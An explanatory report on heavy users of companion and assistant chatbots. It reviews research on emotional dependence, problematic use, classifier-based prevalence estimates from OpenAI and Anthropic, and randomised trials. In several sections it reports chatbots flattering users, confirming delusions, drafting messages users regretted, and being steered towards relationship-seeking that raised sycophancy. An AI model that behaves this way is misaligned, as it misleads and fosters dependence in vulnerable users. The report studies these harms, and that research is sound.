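# Heavy users of companion and assistant chatbots: where harm concentrates and how models should respond

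## Who are the heaviest chatbot users, and why do averages hide them?

Most people use chatbots for tasks, such as drafting a letter or fixing code. Some also talk to them for company or comfort, and a small number do so heavily. Signs of dependence and harm are more common in this group than among users as a whole.

### Companion and assistant chatbots

A companion chatbot is one that a company sells, or a user sets up, for ongoing social or romantic conversation. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. An assistant chatbot is a general-purpose product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025), a review based on research on close relationships, covers both kinds because some people also turn to general-purpose chatbots for social needs.

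Some companion users spend hours a day with their chatbot. Smith and colleagues cite a survey of 19 Replika users who averaged two to three hours a day, and another survey in which 88% of 145 users called the chatbot their partner. These samples are small, and the respondents were probably keener than most users. Use was much lower in a four-week trial of ChatGPT that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 adults in the United States. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the five minutes the researchers had asked for.

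Whether someone uses a companion or an assistant chatbot is only a rough guide to what they do with it. Fang and colleagues had a third of their participants discuss a personal topic with ChatGPT each day to imitate a companion chatbot. Even rare patterns of use can involve many people because assistant chatbots have so many users. According to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from the 900 million that CTV News reported for late February, so one user in a thousand would be 1.2 million people.

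### Heavy use, affective use, dependence and problematic use

Four terms are easy to run together, and a person can fit one of them without fitting the others.

Heavy users use chatbots far more than is typical. Researchers often define them as the top tenth of users by time spent or number of messages. Heavy use is not necessarily harmful. A programmer who keeps an assistant chatbot open all day at work is a heavy user but may never tell it anything personal.

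In affective use, a person seeks or expresses emotion, such as comfort, affection or company. This use need not be heavy or dependent. A widower might tell a chatbot about his day for ten minutes each evening, see his friends at the weekend, and not much mind if the service closed.

Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot for comfort or validation so much that a person becomes distressed without it or neglects other relationships. It does not require long hours of use. Someone who consults a chatbot for five minutes before every difficult phone call, and panics when the app is down, may be dependent.

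Problematic use is use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. Researchers measure it with questionnaires and disagree on whether to call it "addiction". A person's use can be problematic even if they feel no affection for the chatbot. For example, a student might ask an assistant chatbot idle questions until three in the morning, miss lectures, and be unable to stop despite trying.

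The last case is plausible. Fang and colleagues describe a pattern in which high scores for dependence and problematic use went with practical conversations, such as asking for advice or explanations, that had little emotional content. They linked each element to the outcomes separately, so the elements need not occur together in any one person. They also cite video game research in which heavily involved players did better than lonely casual players. Time spent is therefore a poor substitute for asking what a person does with the chatbot and what happens when it is unavailable.

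### What an average leaves out

Time spent with chatbots has a skewed distribution, in which most people spend little time and a few spend far more than the average. Adult height, by comparison, is roughly symmetrical, with about as many people above the average as below it and nobody five times as tall as the average. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the lightest user averaged 1.01 minutes a day and the heaviest 27.65, more than five times the mean.

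The long right-hand stretch of the distribution is its tail, and the heavy-user tail is the small group of users at the far end. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over three million conversations and found that this group accounts for a disproportionate share of affective use.

How much use counts as heavy depends on the comparison group. Phang and colleagues defined "power users" of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken form of the service, as anyone among its top 1,000 users by messages on a given day. For the trial, which they also analysed, they split participants into tenths by total time. Someone who spent 28 minutes a day was at the very top of the trial but would have been well below average among the 19 Replika users.

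Skew matters because an average can move one way while a minority moves sharply the other way. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people use a chatbot for a month and rate their well-being before and after, on a scale where higher is better. For 950 of them the score rises by 0.1 points. For the other 50 it falls by 1 point. The average change is

(950 × 0.1 − 50 × 1) / 1,000 = (95 − 50) / 1,000 = +0.045.

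A study that published only this figure would report a slight benefit, even though one user in twenty is much worse off. Loneliness scores at the start of the ChatGPT trial had a standard deviation (a measure of how far people typically are from the average) of 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 4. A change of a full point on such a scale is large for one person, and a change of 0.1 is hardly noticeable.

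The median, which is the score of the middle person, also hides the fifty people who got worse. In the example, the median is an improvement of 0.1, which is higher than the mean. Researchers could reveal the decline by counting the people who got worse by more than a set amount, or by calculating a separate average for each tenth of users by time spent, as Phang and colleagues did for the trial. If all fifty belonged to the heaviest tenth, the average change in that tenth would be −0.45. Neither method would show whether the chatbot had caused the decline, since people going through a divorce, for example, might both feel worse and talk to a chatbot more.

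A study may also contain hardly any rare cases. If a severe reaction affects one user in 1,000, a random sample of 981 people has about a 37% chance of including nobody who has it. The ChatGPT trial may also have had a smaller share of extreme users than ordinary life. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished. Most of those aimed for little more than the required minutes, and the researchers, who watched for extreme use throughout, saw none. The trial is therefore much better evidence about people who use ChatGPT somewhat more than others than about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

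### Rates per message, per conversation and per user

Published figures on emotional use are also hard to compare because researchers count different things. Most of these figures come from classifiers, which are automated programs, often language models, that label whether a message or conversation shows a given sign, such as the user seeking comfort. The researcher then has to choose what total to divide the count by.

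Take another invented case, a service with 100 users. Ninety-nine of them hold 10 conversations each, of 10 messages. Nine of these ninety-nine have a single conversation with a single comfort-seeking message in it. The hundredth user holds 100 conversations of 40 messages, and half of those conversations contain 10 comfort-seeking messages each. All of the following figures are correct:

| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
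|---|---|---|
| Messages that seek comfort | 509 of 13,900 | 3.7% |
| Conversations with at least one such message | 59 of 1,090 | 5.4% |
| Users with at least one such conversation | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Users for whom half or more of their conversations are of this kind | 1 of 100 | 1% |

A headline could report comfort-seeking as either 1% or 10%, even with no errors in the data. The per-message and per-conversation rates also depend heavily on one person, who wrote 500 of the 509 messages.

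The problem arises even within the ChatGPT trial. Phang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues ran the same classifiers on the trial's chats, but Phang and colleagues calculated rates by conversation and Fang and colleagues by message. The two papers therefore report different percentages for the same behaviour by the same people.

Counting by conversation introduces its own bias. In the trial data, Phang and colleagues marked a whole conversation as positive if the classifier flagged any message in it, which they warn tends to produce false positives in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly mark about 10% of ten-message conversations (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 63% of hundred-message ones (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). People who hold long conversations would then look more emotional than they are. Phang and colleagues ran an additional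 analysis to adjust for this. For everyday ChatGPT use outside the trial, they applied the classifiers to each conversation as a whole, so the two halves of the paper use slightly different procedures.

Most readers want to know how many people are affected, and rates per user come closest to measuring that. These rates still require a threshold. Phang and colleagues calculated the share of each person's conversations that a classifier flagged, but someone must then decide whether 1% or 50% is enough to count someone as affected. The rate also depends on the period studied, since more people will have at least one emotional conversation in a year than in a week.

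One person may also be counted as several users. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, who counted logged-in users by account and logged-out users by browser cookie. Anyone with two accounts or two devices could therefore be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. If it does, the true number of people is below 1.2 billion, and a heavy user who splits their time between two accounts appears as two lighter users.

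### The four questionnaires

Researchers use classifiers to analyze what people write to a chatbot, but rely on questionnaires to learn how people feel and live. The four questionnaires that Fang and colleagues used appear repeatedly in this field, and the table shows the versions used in their trial. For each questionnaire, the researchers averaged each person's answers after reversing the scores for items worded in the opposite direction, such as "I am an outgoing person" on the loneliness scale.

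| Questionnaire | What people report | Items and range | A higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULS-8, a short UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often they feel left out, isolated or without companionship | 8 items, from 1 (never) to 4 (often) | More loneliness |
| LSNS-6, a short Lubben Social Network Scale | How many relatives and friends they are in touch with, can confide in and can ask for help | 6 items, from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more) | More social contact |
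| ADS-9, the Affective Dependence Scale (its "craving" part only) | Whether they need the chatbot and would suffer without it | 5 items, from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | More emotional dependence |
| PCUS, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Constant thoughts of the chatbot, failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, neglected tasks | 11 items, from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | More problematic use |

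The ULS-8, which measures loneliness, and the LSNS-6, which measures social networks, are older than modern chatbots and concern life in general. They belong together because how lonely people feel doesn't always match how many friends and relatives they have. Outside chatbot research, the LSNS-6 is usually scored as a sum from 0 to 30, and *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation*, a population study, treats a total below 12 as a sign of isolation. That cutoff would be an average of 2 on the trial's scale, where participants started at 3.23. The comparison is approximate because the standard wording, given in *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, covers relatives and friends whom the respondent sees or hears from at least once a month, whereas Fang and colleagues asked about contact since the previous week.

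The ADS-9 originally measured dependence on other people. Fang and colleagues adapted its five craving items by replacing the other person with "the chatbot". Some of the resulting wording suits a partner better than software. For example, participants had to say whether they feel "an unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot "distances itself" from them. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, changed the wording further and had five experts check it, so its scores are not interchangeable with those from Fang and colleagues' trial.

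The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) was written specifically for ChatGPT. Its developers tested it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults, according to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review that lists at least seven instruments for problematic chatbot use, each supported by only a few studies. Many other researchers adapt scales made for computers or social media. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a survey of the literature, lists such measures, as well as some studies of "problematic AI use" that never define the term. The shares of "problematic users" reported in different studies may therefore not be comparable.

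The scores are also skewed. After a week of use, participants in the ChatGPT trial averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, on scales whose lowest possible score is 1, so most people disagreed with nearly every item. Someone who fully agreed with one item on the problematic use scale (PCUS), for example that they were losing sleep because of the chatbot, and fully disagreed with the other ten would score 1.36, above the average. When such an average rises by a few hundredths of a point, the cause may be a slight shift in many people or a serious change in a few.

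## How concentrated is emotional use of chatbots?

Questionnaires only reach people who agree to fill them in, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also run classifiers over millions of conversations in their own logs. Both found that emotional use makes up a small part of the total. OpenAI also followed individual users over time and found that, even among heavy users, a small minority had far more than their share of the emotional conversations.

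### Heavy voice users of ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues wrote 25 classifiers, called EmoClassifiersV1. Each is a question about all or part of a conversation, which a language model answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Five top-level classifiers cover broad themes in a whole conversation: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. The other twenty detect specific cues. Twelve apply to the user's messages, such as whether the user is seeking comfort or is distressed that the chatbot was unavailable. Six apply to the chatbot's messages, such as whether it used a pet name. Two apply to a message and its reply together, such as whether the user and the chatbot adopted a title like "girlfriend".

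Each specific classifier runs only if a related top-level classifier is positive. If someone asks for a pasta recipe, all the top-level classifiers should be negative, and the program records a "no" for all twenty cues without checking them. If someone writes that nobody has phoned all week, the loneliness classifier should be positive, and the program then checks whether the user wants company from the chatbot. This saves a lot of computation, since most conversations have no emotional content, but the program misses any cue whose related top-level classifiers are all negative. The researchers also instruct the model to disregard fiction that the user wants help with, so a novelist's love scene should not count. They checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples, and they treat the results as a description of broad patterns.

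Users who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day of the study counted as power users from then on, even if they later used ChatGPT less. The comparison group was a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users. Power users tended to trigger all the classifiers more often, and they triggered a few, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

To see whether a few people accounted for this difference, the researchers took the roughly 6,000 power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English and ranked them by the share of their conversations that triggered each classifier. For most classifiers, most people triggered it in under 1% of their conversations, if ever. The share rises in the top tenth of users, and for a few people it passes 50%.

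This last tenth contains the people with the most emotional conversations, who are not necessarily the people who used ChatGPT most. The ranking of users also changes from one classifier to the next, so the people who most often sought support may not be the ones the chatbot most often called "honey". Because all 6,000 were unusually heavy users, the curves cannot show what share of all ChatGPT users is like the people in this tenth.

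A short survey of both groups received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. The two groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority in either group considered it a friend. For about 400 people, the researchers could compare survey answers with conversations. Those who called ChatGPT a friend also triggered the classifiers for affection and support-seeking more often, which suggests the classifiers detect something users would recognise in themselves. The respondents were self-selected, and the survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, even though Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

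The researchers also looked for change over about three months. For each power user with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. Most of the lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group of users became steadily more emotional. Some of the declines may reflect how people entered the study. They joined on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so if their heaviest days were also their most emotional, a return to normal use would look like a decline. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or an event in the person's life caused the increases.

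The results cover only spoken English conversations with the models of late 2024. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text in their 981-person trial, voice users were not clearly more emotional, so people who want an emotional conversation probably choose to speak. The curves may therefore overstate emotional use among heavy users who type. They also exclude people who type to ChatGPT about their troubles for hours but never use voice.

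Heavy users also tend to have longer conversations, which are more prone to false positives. Phang and colleagues tested how much this mattered in the trial data. Take a conversation with N classified messages, of which the classifier flagged m. They replaced the yes-or-no result with the chance of finding at least one flagged message among K messages drawn at random:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

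C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If K is 10, a hundred-message conversation with one flagged message scores 0.1 instead of 1. With this adjustment, the heaviest users scored somewhat lower relative to the others, but they still had more emotional conversations. Conversation length alone therefore probably doesn't explain the concentration.

The study also covers fewer conversations than OpenAI's summary for general readers may suggest. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the summary, mentions "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". The paper describes about 36 million classifications of just over 3 million conversations.

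### OpenAI's estimates for all weekly users

In October 2025, OpenAI published rates for its users as a whole in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, a post mainly about improvements to the model's replies.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
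| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same figure for suicidal planning and 560,000 for psychosis or mania. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

The estimates are uncertain because the signs are rare. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 for attachment, that would be 800,000 people, or two-thirds of the 1.2 million. The system also misses people, including anyone who is attached to ChatGPT but doesn't express it in words. OpenAI warned that the numbers could change substantially as its methods improved.

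The two attachment figures together give a rough idea of how much of these users' activity is emotional. If all the flagged messages came from the flagged users, and those users sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages would show attachment (0.03 / 0.15). If they sent five times as many, it would be one in 25. OpenAI did not say how active they were, so both are possible. It also didn't say whether the same people appear each week, so the 1.2 million could be a fairly stable group of attached users or a changing one in which many people show attachment only briefly.

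OpenAI does not appear to have updated these rates for its users as a whole, even though ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users. It did release its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026 (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). Applying the 2025 percentages to today's users would mean assuming that neither the users nor the models have changed.

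### Support and companionship on Claude

Anthropic's first study of the subject, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), found that 131,484 of about 4.5 million conversations, or 2.9%, were affective. The researchers drew the sample at random from two weeks in April 2025, using only conversations from adults with free or Pro accounts. They removed those in which people wanted a piece of writing, such as a story or a blog post, and had Claude sort the rest using Clio, an Anthropic tool that summarizes groups of conversations without showing researchers the conversations themselves.

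Most of these involved advice on relationships or coaching in personal growth. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%, partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage it. People who came for company often wrote about persistent loneliness or existential dread. Some of the longer conversations began with a request for counselling or coaching and gradually turned into companionship.

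Users' language also became slightly more positive between the first three and last three messages of supportive conversations. Anthropic found that this average did not hide a sizeable group whose mood fell sharply. These findings are of limited reassurance, because people often begin by describing a problem and then discuss it more neutrally, and nobody measured how they felt the next day.

The study is less informative about concentration, because randomly sampling conversations breaks up heavy users' histories. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), no affective category contained more than 1.15 conversations per user, so a few power users did not drive the results. But if everyone who sought companionship had 20 such conversations in those two weeks, and Anthropic sampled one conversation in 100, each person in the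 sample would still contribute only about 1.1 conversations on average. Anthropic notes that power users may exist and that it did not analyze the data by user.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of sampled conversations from March and April 2026 were requests for personal guidance. This is about twice the 2025 figure, but it does not show that emotional use doubled. The 2026 category covers any question about what someone should do in their own life, including questions about careers and money that may have little emotional content. Anthropic also kept only one conversation per user, which it had not done in 2025.

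### Severe cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of a narrower set of worrying conversations. The researchers asked how often Claude might lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does afterwards, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also rated four "amplifying factors", such as attachment, that might make it more likely.

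The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each measure. The table shows the rates of "severe" ratings from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Measure | What "severe" means | Frequency |
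|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or may be in danger | 1 in 300 |
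| Attachment | The user's sense of self is bound up with the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot function without the chatbot | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the chatbot as a supreme authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The overall rate is therefore low partly because people use Claude so much for coding. If programmers doubled their use and everyone else's use stayed the same, the overall rate would fall even though nobody would be better off.

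Conversations with severe attachment often involved a long-running romance, with anniversaries and files that preserved the partner's "memory" between sessions. Across moderate and severe cases, people most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. Most were attached to Claude itself rather than to a character they had invented. About a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people whose other support had collapsed, and most came from people who had some support but found it lacking.

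Some users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message may not return to the same conversation to say so.

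The severe rates depend on where Claude, the grader, set the boundary between moderate and severe. In a check against human labels, over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a moderate case rated severe would pass. Moderate attachment was more than twice as common as severe attachment, so even a slight tendency to rate too high would noticeably inflate the severe rate. The screening step would have lowered the rates, because it dropped about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases.

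The study also cannot show how many people are involved. A rate of 1 in 1,200 comes to about 1,250 conversations with severe attachment in the sample, but Sharma and colleagues did not link conversations by the same person. These conversations could come from about 1,250 people or from far fewer who talk to Claude many times a day. For the same reason, comparing the rate with OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users would not show which chatbot has more attached users.

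To look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these for longer. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started to leave ratings. Users may also complain less about basic mistakes as models make fewer of them, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of the rated ones.

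*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on a Reddit forum, offers some evidence, independent of the AI companies, that emotional use has risen. The share of posts that mentioned attachment to AI or companionship with it grew from 0.6% in January 2023 to 3.8% in April 2025, and the share about emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7% to 3.0%. Both began to climb around May 2024. People who post about ChatGPT are not typical users, but this increase cannot be explained by who clicks on Anthropic's feedback buttons.

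Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgment, but above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief. A person who still believes that their neighbours are spying on them has no reason to give a poor rating to the chatbot that agreed. A company that relied on user ratings alone would therefore miss some of its chatbot's most serious failures.

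### Companion apps

These low rates do not apply to companion chatbots, whose main purpose is emotional use. Calling the chatbot a boyfriend is very unusual on ChatGPT, but a Replika user who does so may be using the product as marketed. A classifier for affection would therefore flag much of the ordinary use of companion apps and would do little to identify people who can't stop or who neglect their friends.

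Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), although that total may include many people who tried the app once. The paper also cites surveys in which 16% of US adults said they had used AI for companionship and 24% said they had used a chatbot for mental health. These shares aren't directly comparable to the 2.9% of Claude conversations that were affective, because the surveys counted people who had ever used AI in these ways, while Anthropic counted conversations.

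Some people use companion apps for practical tasks. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), conversations on Character.AI fell into two groups, coding help and personal disclosure, while those with GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, split between casual chat and emotional support. Replika conversations were either brief introductions or long sessions of venting and roleplay. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion communities on Reddit, includes 2,500 posts about the poster's own chatbot. These were mostly about companionship and romance, and fairly rarely about sexual roleplay, though people may be less willing to discuss that in public.

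### Missing figures

No provider appears to have published rates of harm by amount of use, for instance for each tenth of users from lightest to heaviest. OpenAI's 0.15% figure therefore doesn't show whether attachment is concentrated among heavy users. If attachment were equally common at every level of use, the rate would be 0.15% in each tenth. If all the attached users were in the heaviest tenth, the rate there would be 1.5%, and more than 98% of the heaviest users would still show no sign of attachment.

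OpenAI should be able to work this out, since Phang and colleagues already linked classifier results to individual accounts for months. Anthropic has so far published results by conversation, and its summary of the disempowerment study suggests that user-level research could lead to better safeguards. A useful table would also show how many people remain in the affected group from month to month and include some measure of how they are doing away from the chatbot. A log can show that someone calls Claude their only friend, but not whether they have stopped seeing other people.

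Outside researchers can rarely fill the gap themselves. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three research groups each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations from spring 2026. The company believes this was the first public project of its kind. The groups chose their own questions and saw only aggregated results. The University of Oxford group is studying how people feel while they use Claude. The other two looked at how people work with it and how much time it saves them.

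## Does chatbot use cause the harm seen among heavy users?

Heavy use and poor well-being often go together, and there are three main explanations. Chatbot use may harm people, for instance by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. People who are already lonely or distressed may turn to chatbots more. Or a third factor may cause both. Someone who loses their job, for example, may feel worse and also have more time to chat.

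All three explanations can be true at once. A lonely person might start talking to a chatbot for comfort, stop calling friends, and become lonelier. But how much each explanation contributes affects what would help. If use causes the harm, using chatbots less should help. If distress mainly causes the use, a time limit might only take away a comfort, although heavy use could still be a warning sign.

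Researchers can best separate these explanations with a randomised trial. If a trial assigns people to chatbots at random, the groups should start out alike on average, in loneliness, job losses and everything else, so any later difference must come from the chatbot or from chance. Two large month-long trials randomised the kind of chatbot people used and what they talked about. Neither randomised how much time people spent, so neither directly tested whether heavy use causes harm.

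### Time spent in the ChatGPT trial

In the four-week trial of ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups of about 109 people, each with a different combination of chatbot and topic. The chatbot replied in text, in a neutral and professional voice, or in a more expressive, "engaging" voice. Some participants could talk about anything. Others received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or non-personal, such as discussing how historical events shaped modern technology.

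The table shows the main end-of-trial differences that the researchers reported in March 2025. The figures appear to be points on each questionnaire's own scale.

| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice rather than text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice rather than text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal rather than open-ended topics | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
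| One standard deviation more time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

All of these differences are small. The largest, 0.11 points, is about a seventh of the standard deviation of dependence scores after the first week. People's starting points mattered far more. With other factors held constant, a person who began one point lonelier than someone else ended about 0.88 points lonelier.

The differences between voice and text are also less certain than they would normally be in a randomised trial, because the researchers adjusted for time spent. Voice users chatted for longer, at 5.56 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one, against 4.35 for text. Someone who spent five minutes a day was therefore a fairly light user in the voice groups but a fairly heavy one in the text group. Adjusting for time means comparing these different kinds of people, which random assignment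 should prevent.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), another version of the paper and apparently a revision, omits these findings. It reports no significant effects of the assigned chatbots or topics, even though the conversations differed between conditions. The safest conclusion is that neither voice nor topic had an effect large enough for this trial to detect.

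Both versions report that people who used ChatGPT more did worse. Phang and colleagues found that, by the end, participants in the top deciles for total time socialised less, had become more dependent on ChatGPT, and showed more problematic use. This is the trial's most direct evidence about heavy use, but it is observational, because the researchers asked for only five minutes of use a day and participants chose whether to do more.

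The analysis accounted for people's starting scores, which rules out the simplest alternative, that the heaviest users were lonelier from the beginning, but it does not rule out the effects of changes during the month. If someone's flatmate moved out in the second week, they might see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, and the analysis would link the two even if the chatbot had no effect. The starting scores for dependence and problematic use came from the end of the first week, because people could not rate their need for the chatbot before using it. Any dependence that developed in the first few days is therefore included in the starting score.

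The random assignment provides an indirect test of whether time does harm. People spent longer with the voice chatbots, so if extra time were harmful in itself, the voice groups should have ended up worse off. The engaging voice with no set topic was also the most common condition in the top tenth of users. Yet the apparent revision found no significant differences between conditions. This is only weak evidence that time is harmless, because the groups' use differed by less than two minutes a day and a voice may have benefits that offset any harm from extra time.

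The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial therefore cannot show that ChatGPT caused either change, or rule out that all nine versions were equally harmful, or equally helpful, compared with not using a chatbot.

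More than 60% of those who enrolled are missing from the results, partly because the researchers excluded people who skipped the daily task three days in a row, averaged fewer than 10 messages per session, or did not complete a main survey within 72 hours. Someone who stopped because the chatbot upset them, or who felt too low to fill in forms, would not be in the data.

### Making a chatbot more or less like a friend

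In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised how strongly a chatbot acted as a friend or partner, for example by professing feelings or an interest in a continuing bond. This relationship-seeking behaviour is closer to the suspected cause of attachment.

They did this with a steering vector. A language model turns a conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model towards some behaviour:

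new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the vector's strength. At 0 the model behaves normally, positive values make it warmer and more personal, and negative values make it colder and more formal. Kirk and colleagues found the vector using thousands of pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the other more likely. They used Llama-3.1-70B, whose internal workings are open to researchers.

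Instructing a model to be friendly or distant would have been easier, but participants could have talked it out of that role. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different style, such as that of a close friend, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given only instructions. This test used a somewhat stronger setting than the trials.

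The vector also increased the model's sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the coldest test setting to 88.6% at the warmest. The trials used a narrower range, but some of the results below may still be due to flattery rather than friendliness.

The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and race. For four weeks, participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five levels of λ, from −1 to +1, to conversations about either their emotional life or UK policy, and to a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started using the chatbot stayed to the end, far more than in the ChatGPT trial. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single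 session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

In a survey before the main trial, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. They mostly used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT (68%) rather than dedicated companions (5%). Heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely as others to have used it in this way, and any of the three explanations could account for this link.

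People found the chatbot most engaging, and became most attached to it, at a moderately relationship-seeking setting (λ = 0.5). The warmest version was less appealing, perhaps because people dislike a chatbot that claims too much human experience. The researchers tested only five settings, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

Ordinary chatbots may not be far from the setting that produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking scores had risen by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 behaved like the steered Llama at λ = 0.28, roughly halfway between Llama's normal behaviour and that setting. Another language model scored one reply per model to each of 100 test prompts, so the scores are weak evidence of how these models behave in long conversations.

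### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Addiction research distinguishes liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but smokers may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues looked for early signs of this gap between wanting and liking.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the relationship-seeking chatbots less engaging than at first and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They found the two about equally helpful throughout.

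The main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how strongly people agreed each Friday that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Averaged over the month, people using the relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher. Distress also rose over time in every group, and more steeply with friendlier chatbots. Meanwhile, people's early excitement and their sense of being understood by the chatbot both declined, whereas in a good friendship the sense of being understood may deepen as the excitement fades.

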